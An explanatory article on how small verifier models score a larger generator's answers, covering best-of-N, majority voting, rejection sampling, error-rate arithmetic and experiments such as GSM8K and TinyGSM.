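# Small verifiers for large language models: how they improve sampling and training, and when they fail to

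## What a verifier is, and how a small one can help a larger model

A large language model's answer to a question can vary between attempts, so a model that gets a maths problem wrong on one try may get it right on another. A verifier is a second model that judges the answers of the first, called the generator, without access to the correct answer. Most verifiers return a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right, though some return a yes or no and others write comments.

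Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, include a problem about a kennel. It keeps three German shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms of food a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. How much food do the dogs need in a week? Their models produced these solutions, among others:

- 5 × 7 = 35 for the shepherds and 2 × 7 = 14 for the bulldogs, so 49 kilograms.
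- 5 × 7 = 35 for the shepherds and 3 × 7 = 21 for the bulldogs, so 56 kilograms.
- 3 × 5 = 15 and 2 × 3 = 6, so 21 kilograms a day and 147 a week.

The right answer is 147. Choosing the most common answer would not help, because each answer appears once. A verifier that scored the solutions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 would pick out the correct one. It could do this without solving the problem, just by giving a low score to any solution that never uses the number of shepherds.

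A widely repeated claim is that feedback from a small, specialised model can improve a larger and stronger one. Two sources are usually cited for this. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter classifier to train a 280-billion-parameter model.

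A weaker model can help a stronger one partly because some tasks are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them together to confirm the result is easy. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, note that other tasks are easy to solve and hard to check. To explain their own result, Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics that separate one generator's good solutions from its bad ones. If so, a small verifier can be useful without being very good at mathematics, but there is less reason to trust it on a generator that makes different kinds of mistakes.

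### Four uses of the feedback

*Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that changes the generator's weights from feedback that acts only while the generator is answering. It divides the second kind by whether the generator sees the verifier's output. In practice, this gives four uses for a verifier.

The simplest way to use a verifier is to choose among finished answers, as in the kennel example. The generator writes several complete solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system returns one. This method doesn't change the generator and preserves the variety of its samples, but it cannot return a solution that the generator never wrote.

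A verifier can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. A process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution, rates several possible next steps, and the system continues from the promising ones. This can steer the generator towards solutions it would rarely find alone, but it also gives the verifier's mistakes a larger effect. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that once a search has discarded every partial solution that leads to the right answer, no later computation can recover that answer.

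A step can be correct without bringing the model closer to an answer. For example, a model may earn a high score for restating the problem. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs a step verifier with a second predictor, which estimates whether the partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The main experiments use a verifier with 7 billion parameters to guide a generator with 1.5 billion, so they are not evidence about small verifiers. The paper also tests a verifier with about 20 million parameters, which reads the generator's internal activations instead of its text.

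A verifier can prompt revision by acting as a critic, writing comments on a draft that the generator uses to write another. In a recent example, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticises drafts by Phi-4 (14 billion). A comment carries more information than a score, but the generator makes the final decision and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

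Finally, the verifier's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The generator, called the policy in this setting, produces answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The generator keeps any improvement when it is later used without the verifier, but it also keeps any tendency to produce answers that score well but aren't good. Over-optimisation begins when a higher verifier score no longer means a better answer. It can also affect selection, because a larger pool of samples is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores well.

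### Measuring generators and verifiers

Best-of-N samples N answers and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. Majority vote, which many papers call self-consistency, uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer among the samples. Hariri and colleagues observe that it is strictly a plurality vote, since the winner may have less than half the votes.

Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. It is the upper limit for any method that only chooses among samples, and it can be high. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the coverage of the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on a set of real software issues rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. Automatic tests could identify the working attempts. In domains without such tests, both majority vote and learned verifiers stopped improving after several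 hundred samples.

Describing the verifier itself requires two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Neither means much alone, since a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect TPR. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Suppose that 40 of 100 sampled answers are right, and that the verifier accepts 32 of those and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 20%. Of the 44 answers it accepts, 32 are right, so its precision is 73%. Picking at random from the accepted answers instead of from all 100 therefore raises accuracy from 40% to 73%. This increase of 33 percentage points is called the verifier gain. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main measure of a verifier's practical value, although it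 compares the verifier only with a single unchecked answer, which is an easy baseline to beat.

### Verifiers and answer checkers

Many papers also use "verifier" for an answer checker, a model with the easier task of comparing an answer with a known correct one. If the correct answer is 147, the checker only has to decide whether "147 kg" or "21 × 7" is equivalent to it.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much easier it is for a model to judge an answer when it can see the correct one. A range of models judged 2,000 answers with and without the correct answer as a reference. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, judged 92.0% correctly with the reference and 74.4% without it. The 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 81.1% to 62.1%. Larger models lost nearly as much. Without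 the reference, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 78.9%, only 4.5 points more than Qwen3-4B.

A model that only compares answers with known correct ones can be very small. *xVerify* (2025) describes one with half a billion parameters that outperforms a 32-billion-parameter judge model at this task. Such a checker is useful in training and benchmarking, where the correct answers are known. Results like this do not support the case for small verifiers, because they do not show that a model of that size could judge an answer to a question nobody has solved yet.

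### What "small" can mean

The term "small verifier" is most useful when it means a verifier with fewer parameters than the generator. But parameter count is a poor guide to how well a model judges. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) finds that smaller models come within about 10% of frontier models in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The smaller models' verdicts varied more from one run to the next, however.

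Training a verifier for its task can also make up for its small size. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter generator reached 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with a trained verifier of its own size. With a trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, it reached 21.7%, slightly more than the 20.6% it reached with an untrained 8-billion-parameter one.

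"Small" may instead refer to the computation each judgement takes. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, paired a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with a 32-billion-parameter generator. The verifier reads each solution once, without the generator's long preliminary reasoning, and returns a score. Scoring 32 solutions took about 2% of the computation used to generate them. A 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its own reasoning before each verdict needed over 50% more computation than generating the solutions did.

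A verifier can require little extra computation without being a small model. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), which is about running models on devices with little memory, adds a single linear layer to the generator that outputs a correctness score. This verifier is as large as the generator, but it reuses computation the generator has already done.

The remaining sense is less ability at the task, which Zhou and colleagues measure by having each verifier solve the problems itself. The most striking evidence that a small verifier can help a larger model comes from cases of this kind, because they rule out the explanation that the verifier was small but better at the task. In one experiment in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a critic that solved 40.0% of the problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, raised a generator's score from 71.7% to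 75.0%. The result is encouraging, but the gain is very small, at two problems out of sixty.

### What to measure the gain against

A verifier can look impressive or useless depending on the baseline. The experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, which paired a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with a 32-billion-parameter generator, is an example. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two years of the AIME, on a broader mathematics benchmark and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the weighted vote, each sample's vote counts in proportion to its verifier score.

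| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote of 32 | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Verifier-weighted vote of 32 | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

On AIME 2024, best-of-32 scores 12.1 points higher than a single answer but 4.3 points lower than a majority vote over the same number of samples. Reporting only the first comparison would wrongly credit the verifier with the gain, since majority voting gains more without it. The weighted vote beats the plain majority vote on all four benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so 2.2 points there is less than one problem.

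Best-of-N is fragile because a single wrong answer with a very high score is enough to make it fail. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports the same weakness at a larger N, with best-of-128 averaging more than 10 points below a weighted vote. Majority vote at the same N is therefore the baseline to look for when answers are short enough to count. Majority vote fails, however, when the most common answer is wrong, and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that its verifier helped mainly in those cases. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the verifier reduced selection error from majority vote's 24.7% to 3.1%, but it added almost nothing on problems where most samples were already right. For proofs or essays, where no two samples match, there is no simple vote to compare with.

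A third possible baseline is a larger generator, which is useful for deciding whether to build a verifier or a bigger model. Cobbe and colleagues used this baseline when they reported that a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model. The smaller system had a hundred attempts at each problem, while the larger model had one.

The strictest comparison holds total computation equal, including the computation used by the verifier. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared a verifier with majority vote in this way, using an 8-billion-parameter model as the generator and a fine-tuned copy of it as the verifier. With the same number of solutions, the verifier clearly outperformed majority vote, and it matched majority vote with a quarter of the solutions. But it wrote 32 separate assessments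 of each solution. When these were counted, the verifier needed eight times the computation to match majority vote, and 128 times to beat majority vote's best result by 3.8%.

This objection is much weaker against a small verifier that reads each answer once. In the experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, the 2% of compute used for verifying would not have been enough to generate even one more solution beyond the 32. Neither calculation includes training the verifier, for which Montgomery and colleagues collected answers from ten models to 32,000 problems.

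## The 2021 grade-school maths experiment

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built their verifier to address a weakness of the language models of 2021. A model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and those models could not go back to correct a mistake, so one early slip usually ruined the answer. Larger models did better, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Extending the trend in their results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of a set of school maths problems, about 57,000 times as many as the 175 billion in their largest model, the biggest version of GPT-3.

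### The problems

GSM8K, the problem set created for the experiment, contains about 7,500 word problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps and needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them.

Cobbe and colleagues had people write the problems and used similarity scores to discourage them from reusing templates, so that a model could not do well by learning a few patterns. Other workers then solved each problem. Where their answers differed from the original, the team fixed or discarded the problem. In a second check on a smaller sample, answers still differed on 1.7% of problems.

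Every answer in GSM8K is a whole number, so a program can mark a solution right or wrong by comparing its last number with the answer key. The verifier's training data consists of solutions marked this way, so it is easy to produce.

### Training the generator

Cobbe and colleagues made the generator by finetuning a GPT-3 model (training it further) on the training problems and their written solutions. They mainly used two sizes, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

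Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for only 2 epochs (passes through the training problems), compared with 20 for the finetuned baseline models. With more epochs, the 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but its coverage over 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell steeply, because the model grew overconfident and its attempts at a problem became too alike. A verifier can only pick from what the generator writes, so the researchers accepted lower accuracy on a single attempt in return for more varied solutions.

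The solutions had to include the working. Training the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer reduced its accuracy from 20.6% to 5.2%. The models also had a calculator. When a model wrote a calculation in a special notation, a program worked out the result and inserted it. This prevented many arithmetic mistakes, so a larger share of the mistakes left for the verifier to catch were in reasoning.

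### Training the verifier

The rest of the recipe has four steps:

1. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Mark each solution right if its final answer matches the key and wrong if it doesn't, ignoring the working.
3. Train the verifier for one epoch to predict these marks.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions and return the one with the highest score.

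The first two steps turn 7,500 problems into about 750,000 marked solutions, and nobody has to read any of them.

The verifier is a language model. Cobbe and colleagues started it as a copy of the finetuned generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3. They suspect that a verifier scores the generator's solutions better when it is familiar with how the generator writes. A verifier smaller than its generator can't start this way, because a copy has the same number of parameters.

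Cobbe and colleagues turned a language model into a verifier by making it output a score. A language model already gives every item in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, that reflects how likely the item is to come next. They reserved one special item for the verifier and computed the score as g × z + b, where z is that item's logit. The numbers g and b are learned in training and are all that they added to the language model.

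The verifier produces a score after every token, and training pushes each score towards 1 if the whole solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the squared difference between the score and this target. Suppose that 30 out of 100 solutions with the same opening line turn out right. The average penalty for a score of s after that line is then 0.3 × (1 − s)² + 0.7 × s², which is smallest when s is 0.3. The verifier therefore learns to estimate, at each point, the chance that a solution starting this way will reach the right answer.

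Cobbe and colleagues added a second penalty, the ordinary language-modelling loss, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. They gave it the same weight as the squared error. Verifiers trained on both did better than verifiers trained on the squared error alone.

### Why score every token?

Cobbe and colleagues also tried a simpler, solution-level verifier, which gave one score to each finished solution. It learned faster at first but soon began to overfit: it kept improving on the training problems but not on new ones. The token-level verifier overtook it and was still improving late in training.

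The kennel problem from the previous section shows what may have gone wrong. Its right answer is 147, so a verifier that scores only finished solutions can predict the marks of all 100 sampled solutions by memorising that number, which doesn't help on any other problem. A token-level verifier can't rely on this, because it gives most of its scores before the final answer appears. After "3 × 5 = 15", for example, it has to base its score on the reasoning so far.

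Cobbe and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and another of their results fits it. They tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. With 20% dropout, the solution-level verifier was about as accurate as the token-level one. The token-level verifier gained only slightly from dropout, as one would expect if it was already memorising less.

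### What the verifier added

With the full training set, the pair of 6-billion-parameter models slightly outperformed the single finetuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues describe this boost as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, if computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, writing 100 solutions with one small model and scoring them with the other takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model.

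The original paper presents most of its results as graphs, but *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest model scored 35% after finetuning alone and 55% with a 175-billion-parameter verifier. When OpenAI announced the work, it reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 had scored 60% on the problems where the system scored 55%.

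With few training problems, the verifier was no better than ordinary finetuning, and OpenAI again attributed this to the verifiers memorising final answers. The 175-billion-parameter generator and verifier needed fewer problems to overtake finetuning than the 6-billion-parameter pair did. This might mean that small verifiers need more training data than large ones, but the generator and verifier changed size together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

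More samples also helped only up to a point. With the 6-billion-parameter pair, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. They improved accuracy further by choosing the final answer by a vote among the highest-scored solutions. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

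### Large generator, small verifier

In the comparison between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the winning system's generator and verifier were the same size, so the result is not evidence about small verifiers. In a separate test, Cobbe and colleagues varied the size of one model while holding the other fixed, and found that a large generator with a small verifier beats the reverse pairing. They add that verification remained "remarkably effective" when the verifier was much smaller than its generator, but they do not state the gain in points.

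The test shows that enlarging the generator raised accuracy more than enlarging the verifier did. This is weaker support for small verifiers than it may seem, because a large generator beats a small one even when neither has a verifier. Measuring how much a small verifier adds requires testing the same large generator with and without it.

Cobbe and colleagues did not directly test their suggestion that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. Their hand-picked examples, scored by a 175-billion-parameter verifier, give mixed evidence. In one, a solution says that someone spent $64 when the total was 64 + 16 + 8 = $88, and the verifier confidently rejects it after that step. In another, the solution subtracts $400 from the price of the wrong piece of jewellery, and the verifier accepts it. One would expect a verifier that mainly checks whether a solution looks plausible to lose track of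 which number belongs to which object.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Because the recipe checks only the final answer, it can label a solution correct even when the reasoning is wrong. For example, someone could solve the kennel problem by multiplying 3 shepherds by 7 days to get 21, then multiplying by 7 again to get the correct answer, 147. The verifier would then train on this solution as a correct example.

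In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people check GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer for wrong steps. The generator and the verifier had 70 billion parameters each. When a majority vote chose the solutions, 11.4% contained at least one wrong step, compared with 4.4% when a verifier trained on final answers helped choose. These figures are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per method and depend on how strictly mistakes are counted. If both checkers had to find a mistake, the rates were 4.8% and 0.6%, and if one was enough, they were 18.0% and 8.3%. The verifier reduced bad reasoning on either count, even though its training data had marked some bad reasoning as correct.

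Surprisingly, the verifier's scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer marks it had trained on. A likely reason is that a bad step leads to a wrong answer much more often than to a right one, so when the verifier trains on many solutions with similar mistakes, most of them have low marks. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset. On yes-or-no questions, for example, bad reasoning can easily lead to the right answer, so the final answer would be a much poorer guide to the quality of the reasoning.

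The result is also evidence against the idea that verifiers rely only on coarse heuristics. But this verifier was as large as its generator, and a much smaller one might be worse at learning to recognise bad steps.

### The missing majority vote

Cobbe and colleagues never compared their verifier with a plain majority vote. They did take a vote among the solutions the verifier scored highest, but that result still depended on the verifier. Plain majority voting became a common baseline only after Wang and colleagues showed how well it worked. With 40 samples and no verifier, it raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

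Uesato and colleagues ran the missing comparison later in 2022. Their finetuned 70-billion-parameter generator solved 58.9% of the problems with a single answer, 77.7% with a majority vote over 96 answers, and 85.2% with a verifier-weighted vote. Voting alone accounts for 18.8 of the 26.3 points gained, and the verifier for the other 7.5. The table gives the same comparison for versions of the generator they prepared in different ways. The prompted versions started from five worked examples instead of being finetuned on written solutions. Reinforcement learning, where used, rewarded correct final answers.

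| Generator (70 billion parameters) | Majority vote of 96 (%) | Verifier-weighted vote of 96 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 58.5 | 72.2 | 13.7 |
| Prompted, then reinforcement learning | 76.5 | 83.4 | 6.9 |
| Finetuned | 77.7 | 85.2 | 7.5 |
| Finetuned, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 85.8 | 6.0 |

The verifier improves on the vote in every row, and it helps the weakest generator most. The finetuned GPT-3 was weaker still, scoring 35% with a single answer. Voting also tends to help weak generators less. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the score of an early 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, only from 14.6% to 23.4%. So a plain vote would probably not have matched the verifier in 2021, but it would have produced part of the 20-point gain.

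### TinyGSM: the same recipe with smaller models

In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tested three small generators, each with verifiers of several sizes. They finetuned the generators on 12.3 million problems in the style of GSM8K, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written along with solutions as short Python programs. They saved the real GSM8K training problems for the verifiers. They sampled 48 solutions to each of these problems, ran the programs and marked them by the final answer alone. As in 2021, training the verifier on a score after every token worked better than training it on one judgement per solution.

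At test time, the verifier chose one of 48 solutions to each problem. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved by each combination. The first row gives the generators' scores for a single answer.

| Verifier | 125-million generator | 350-million generator | 1.3-billion generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| 125 million parameters | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 350 million parameters | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
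| 1.3 billion parameters | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

The last column is the most useful evidence here about small verifiers. A verifier about a tenth of the generator's size added 3.5 points. The 350-million-parameter verifier, about a quarter of the generator's size, added 10.1 points, or about three quarters of the 13.3 points added by a verifier as large as the generator. With 1,319 test problems, chance alone can move a score by two points or so in either direction, so the smallest verifier's gain is not much larger than the noise, but the 350-million-parameter verifier's gain clearly is.

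The table also contradicts the 2021 finding about unequal pairs. The small generator with the large verifier scored 76.1%, and the large generator with the small verifier scored 71.7%. This is probably because the larger generator had little advantage to start with. After training on millions of synthetic problems, the smallest generator was only 5 points behind the largest, whereas the two main GPT-3 models were much further apart, at about 21% and 35%. Whether it is better to enlarge the generator or the verifier seems to depend on how much the generator still gains from being larger.

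A verifier could also help a generator whose solutions it had not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter verifier on solutions from a 350-million-parameter generator, then used it with the 1.3-billion-parameter generator. The pair scored 78.1%, almost the same as the 78.3% in the table. However, the two generators had learned from the same synthetic problems and may have made similar mistakes. Variety in the verifier's training data mattered more. Adding solutions from earlier stages of the generator's training, many of them worse, raised the largest pair's score from 78.9% to 81.5%.

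Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the verifier used coarse heuristics. In one correct solution, its score after each token did not follow the reasoning in any sensible way, although its final score was right. They concluded that the verifier was relying partly on patterns in the generator's output that might not hold elsewhere.

The gains in the table are relative to a single answer. Liu and colleagues say that majority voting was "not particularly helpful" with their models, but they give no score for it. The largest pair beat GPT-3.5, which had written the pair's training problems and scored 77.4% with one attempt at each test problem. The pair has 2.6 billion parameters in total and scored above 80%. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that reaching 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters, but they assumed finetuning on the original 7,500 problems alone.

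### Where GSM8K stands now

GSM8K has become too easy to separate the best models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 leading models solved about 95% of it, and some developers had stopped reporting their scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks, including GSM8K, and found that the top models were nearly indistinguishable on 29 of them. MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems that many later verifier papers use, is also now too easy, with its five best scores between 98.2% and 99.2%.

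Some of the remaining errors come from faults in the benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 GSM8K questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer in the key, or 9% of the sample, though elsewhere in the paper they put the rate at 5%. One question starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) identified further faulty questions that this check missed. The true rate of faulty questions is probably well above the 1.7% that Cobbe and colleagues estimated.

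High scores on GSM8K could come from memorising the questions, which have been public since 2021. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists GSM8K among the benchmarks that are near their ceiling partly because well-known test questions end up in training data. But current models also do well on altered versions. In 2024, adding an irrelevant number to such questions cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with newly written additions, using GPT-4o and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Once additions that a sensible reader might think relevant were excluded, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, within the margin of error. Only 117 of 945 questions remained, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

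GSM8K now has two problems as a benchmark for verifiers. A generator that already solves 95% of it leaves a verifier at most 5 percentage points to gain, and faulty questions may account for much of that. A verifier built from a recent model may also have seen the test questions and their answers during its original training. Its task would then be closer to comparing a solution with a known answer, which is easier than judging the solution without one.

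## The arithmetic of choosing among sampled answers

How much a verifier can help depends on both its own error rates and the generator's accuracy. For a single problem, we can calculate the effect with elementary probability.

### Coverage and precision

Suppose that each of a generator's answers to a problem has a probability p of being right. The chance that one answer is wrong is 1 − p, so the chance that N separate answers are all wrong is (1 − p)^N. Coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is therefore:

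coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the generator is right 10% of the time, its coverage with 20 samples is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With a perfect verifier, which accepts every right answer and no wrong one, accuracy would also be about 88%.

An imperfect verifier accepts some wrong answers too. Of all the generator's answers, a share p × TPR are right and pass the verifier, and a share (1 − p) × FPR are wrong and pass anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the total:

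precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The verifier keeps a fraction TPR of the right answers and a fraction FPR of the wrong ones, so:

odds after acceptance = odds before × TPR / FPR

When a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right triple. If the generator is right half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so 75% of accepted answers are right. If the generator is right 10% of the time, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, so only 25% of accepted answers are right.

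The verifier gain (precision minus the generator's accuracy) is 25 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second. With this verifier, the gain peaks at about 27 points when p is 0.37 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

These formulas don't include the verifier's size or its ability to solve the problem. A small verifier improves on a single answer from a large generator whenever it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. But a large improvement on hard problems requires a very low FPR. Going from 10% accuracy to 90% precision means multiplying the odds that an answer is right by 81, which at a TPR of 90% requires an FPR of about 1%. Raising the TPR helps much less. A TPR of 100% would increase the example verifier's multiplier only from 3 to 3.3, while halving its FPR would double the multiplier to 6.

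### Why more samples stop helping

In rejection sampling, the generator keeps writing answers until the verifier accepts one. The accepted answer is no more likely to be right if it came fiftieth than if it came first, so extra attempts cannot lift accuracy above precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a limit of N attempts, counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing:

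accuracy = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR is the chance that the verifier accepts any one answer. The table applies the formula to the verifier above, with all figures in percent.

| Attempts allowed | Coverage, p = 0.5 | Accuracy, p = 0.5 | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Accuracy, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 74.2 | 41.0 | 22.3 |
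| 20 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 87.8 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 |

On the harder problem, 20 answers would include a right one 88% of the time, but sampling rarely reaches 20 because the verifier accepts an answer after 2.8 attempts on average. Three out of four accepted answers are wrong.

With only one attempt, the verifier lowers the success rate, because it sometimes rejects a right answer and there is no other answer to use. Iyengar found the same with a software agent working on real programming issues, where filtering single attempts through a verifier reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

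Verifier gain describes the limit of many attempts, but it also helps predict the improvement from a few. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran rejection sampling with 144 pairs of generator and verifier. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement considerably better with ten attempts than with three.

### False positives

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives often prevent a weak model from matching a strong one, however many attempts it gets. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each benchmark's own tests served as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of tests determined which programs were really correct.

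Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. In many cases, a weak model's passing programs were right less often than a single unchecked program by GPT-4o. More attempts cannot close that gap, because they do not raise the share of passing programs that are right.

The weak models' passing programs were less reliable because so few of their programs were right to begin with. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests were better at catching the weaker model's mistakes, with 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passing, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. A small verifier paired with a strong generator starts from much better odds. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the example verifier raises the odds of a correct answer from 9:1 to 27:1. That is a precision of 96%, only 6 points above the generator's own accuracy.

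Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where a wrong answer is worse than none, such as code with a hidden security flaw. They gave one point for a right program, deducted points for a wrong one that passed, and treated computation as free. With a deduction of four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough deduction, the best limit was zero.

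The best limit on attempts is low because later acceptances are less reliable. Suppose p is 0.5 for half of the problems and 0.1 for the rest, and the verifier is the same as above. Of the answers it accepts on the first attempt, 56% are right. The easier problems tend to get an accepted answer sooner, so the hard ones make up a growing share of the remaining problems. By the fifth attempt, only 35% of newly accepted answers are right. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit from a right one, the best limit is two attempts.

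Reliability fell steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Rejection sampling or best-of-N?

Most verifiers give a score, so their TPR and FPR depend on the threshold for acceptance. A more lenient threshold accepts more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. Random scores produce a straight diagonal, while a good verifier's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

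Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for any one problem, p and the ROC curve fully determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N. For rejection sampling, accuracy is the precision at the chosen threshold, and the average number of samples is 1/s. For best-of-N, the formula is:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)), and T(F) is the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is F.

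The part after "1 −" is the chance that a wrong answer gets the highest score. Any of the N answers could score highest, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. The other N − 1 must all score lower, which each does with probability ψ(F). The integral averages over the scores a wrong answer might get. For a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1, and the formula reduces to coverage.

If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. For example, with a perfect verifier and p = 0.1, rejection sampling needs 10 samples on average and is always right. Best-of-10 is right 65% of the time, because it draws exactly 10 samples even when the first is right or all 10 are wrong. In practice, best-of-N has the advantage that it uses a fixed number of samples and can generate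 them all in parallel.

The difference in accuracy disappears as the number of samples grows. Both methods then depend on the few answers with the highest scores, and the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner replaces TPR/FPR in the odds formula. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, accuracy reaches 100%.

Gains from the first few samples depend on the opposite end of the curve, so they are a poor guide to results with many samples. Dorner and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and verifiers of 4 and 32 billion parameters. The verifiers did equally well with few samples, but their results differed noticeably with more. Both were larger than the generator, but a small verifier that matches a large one at best-of-4 may also not match it at best-of-64.

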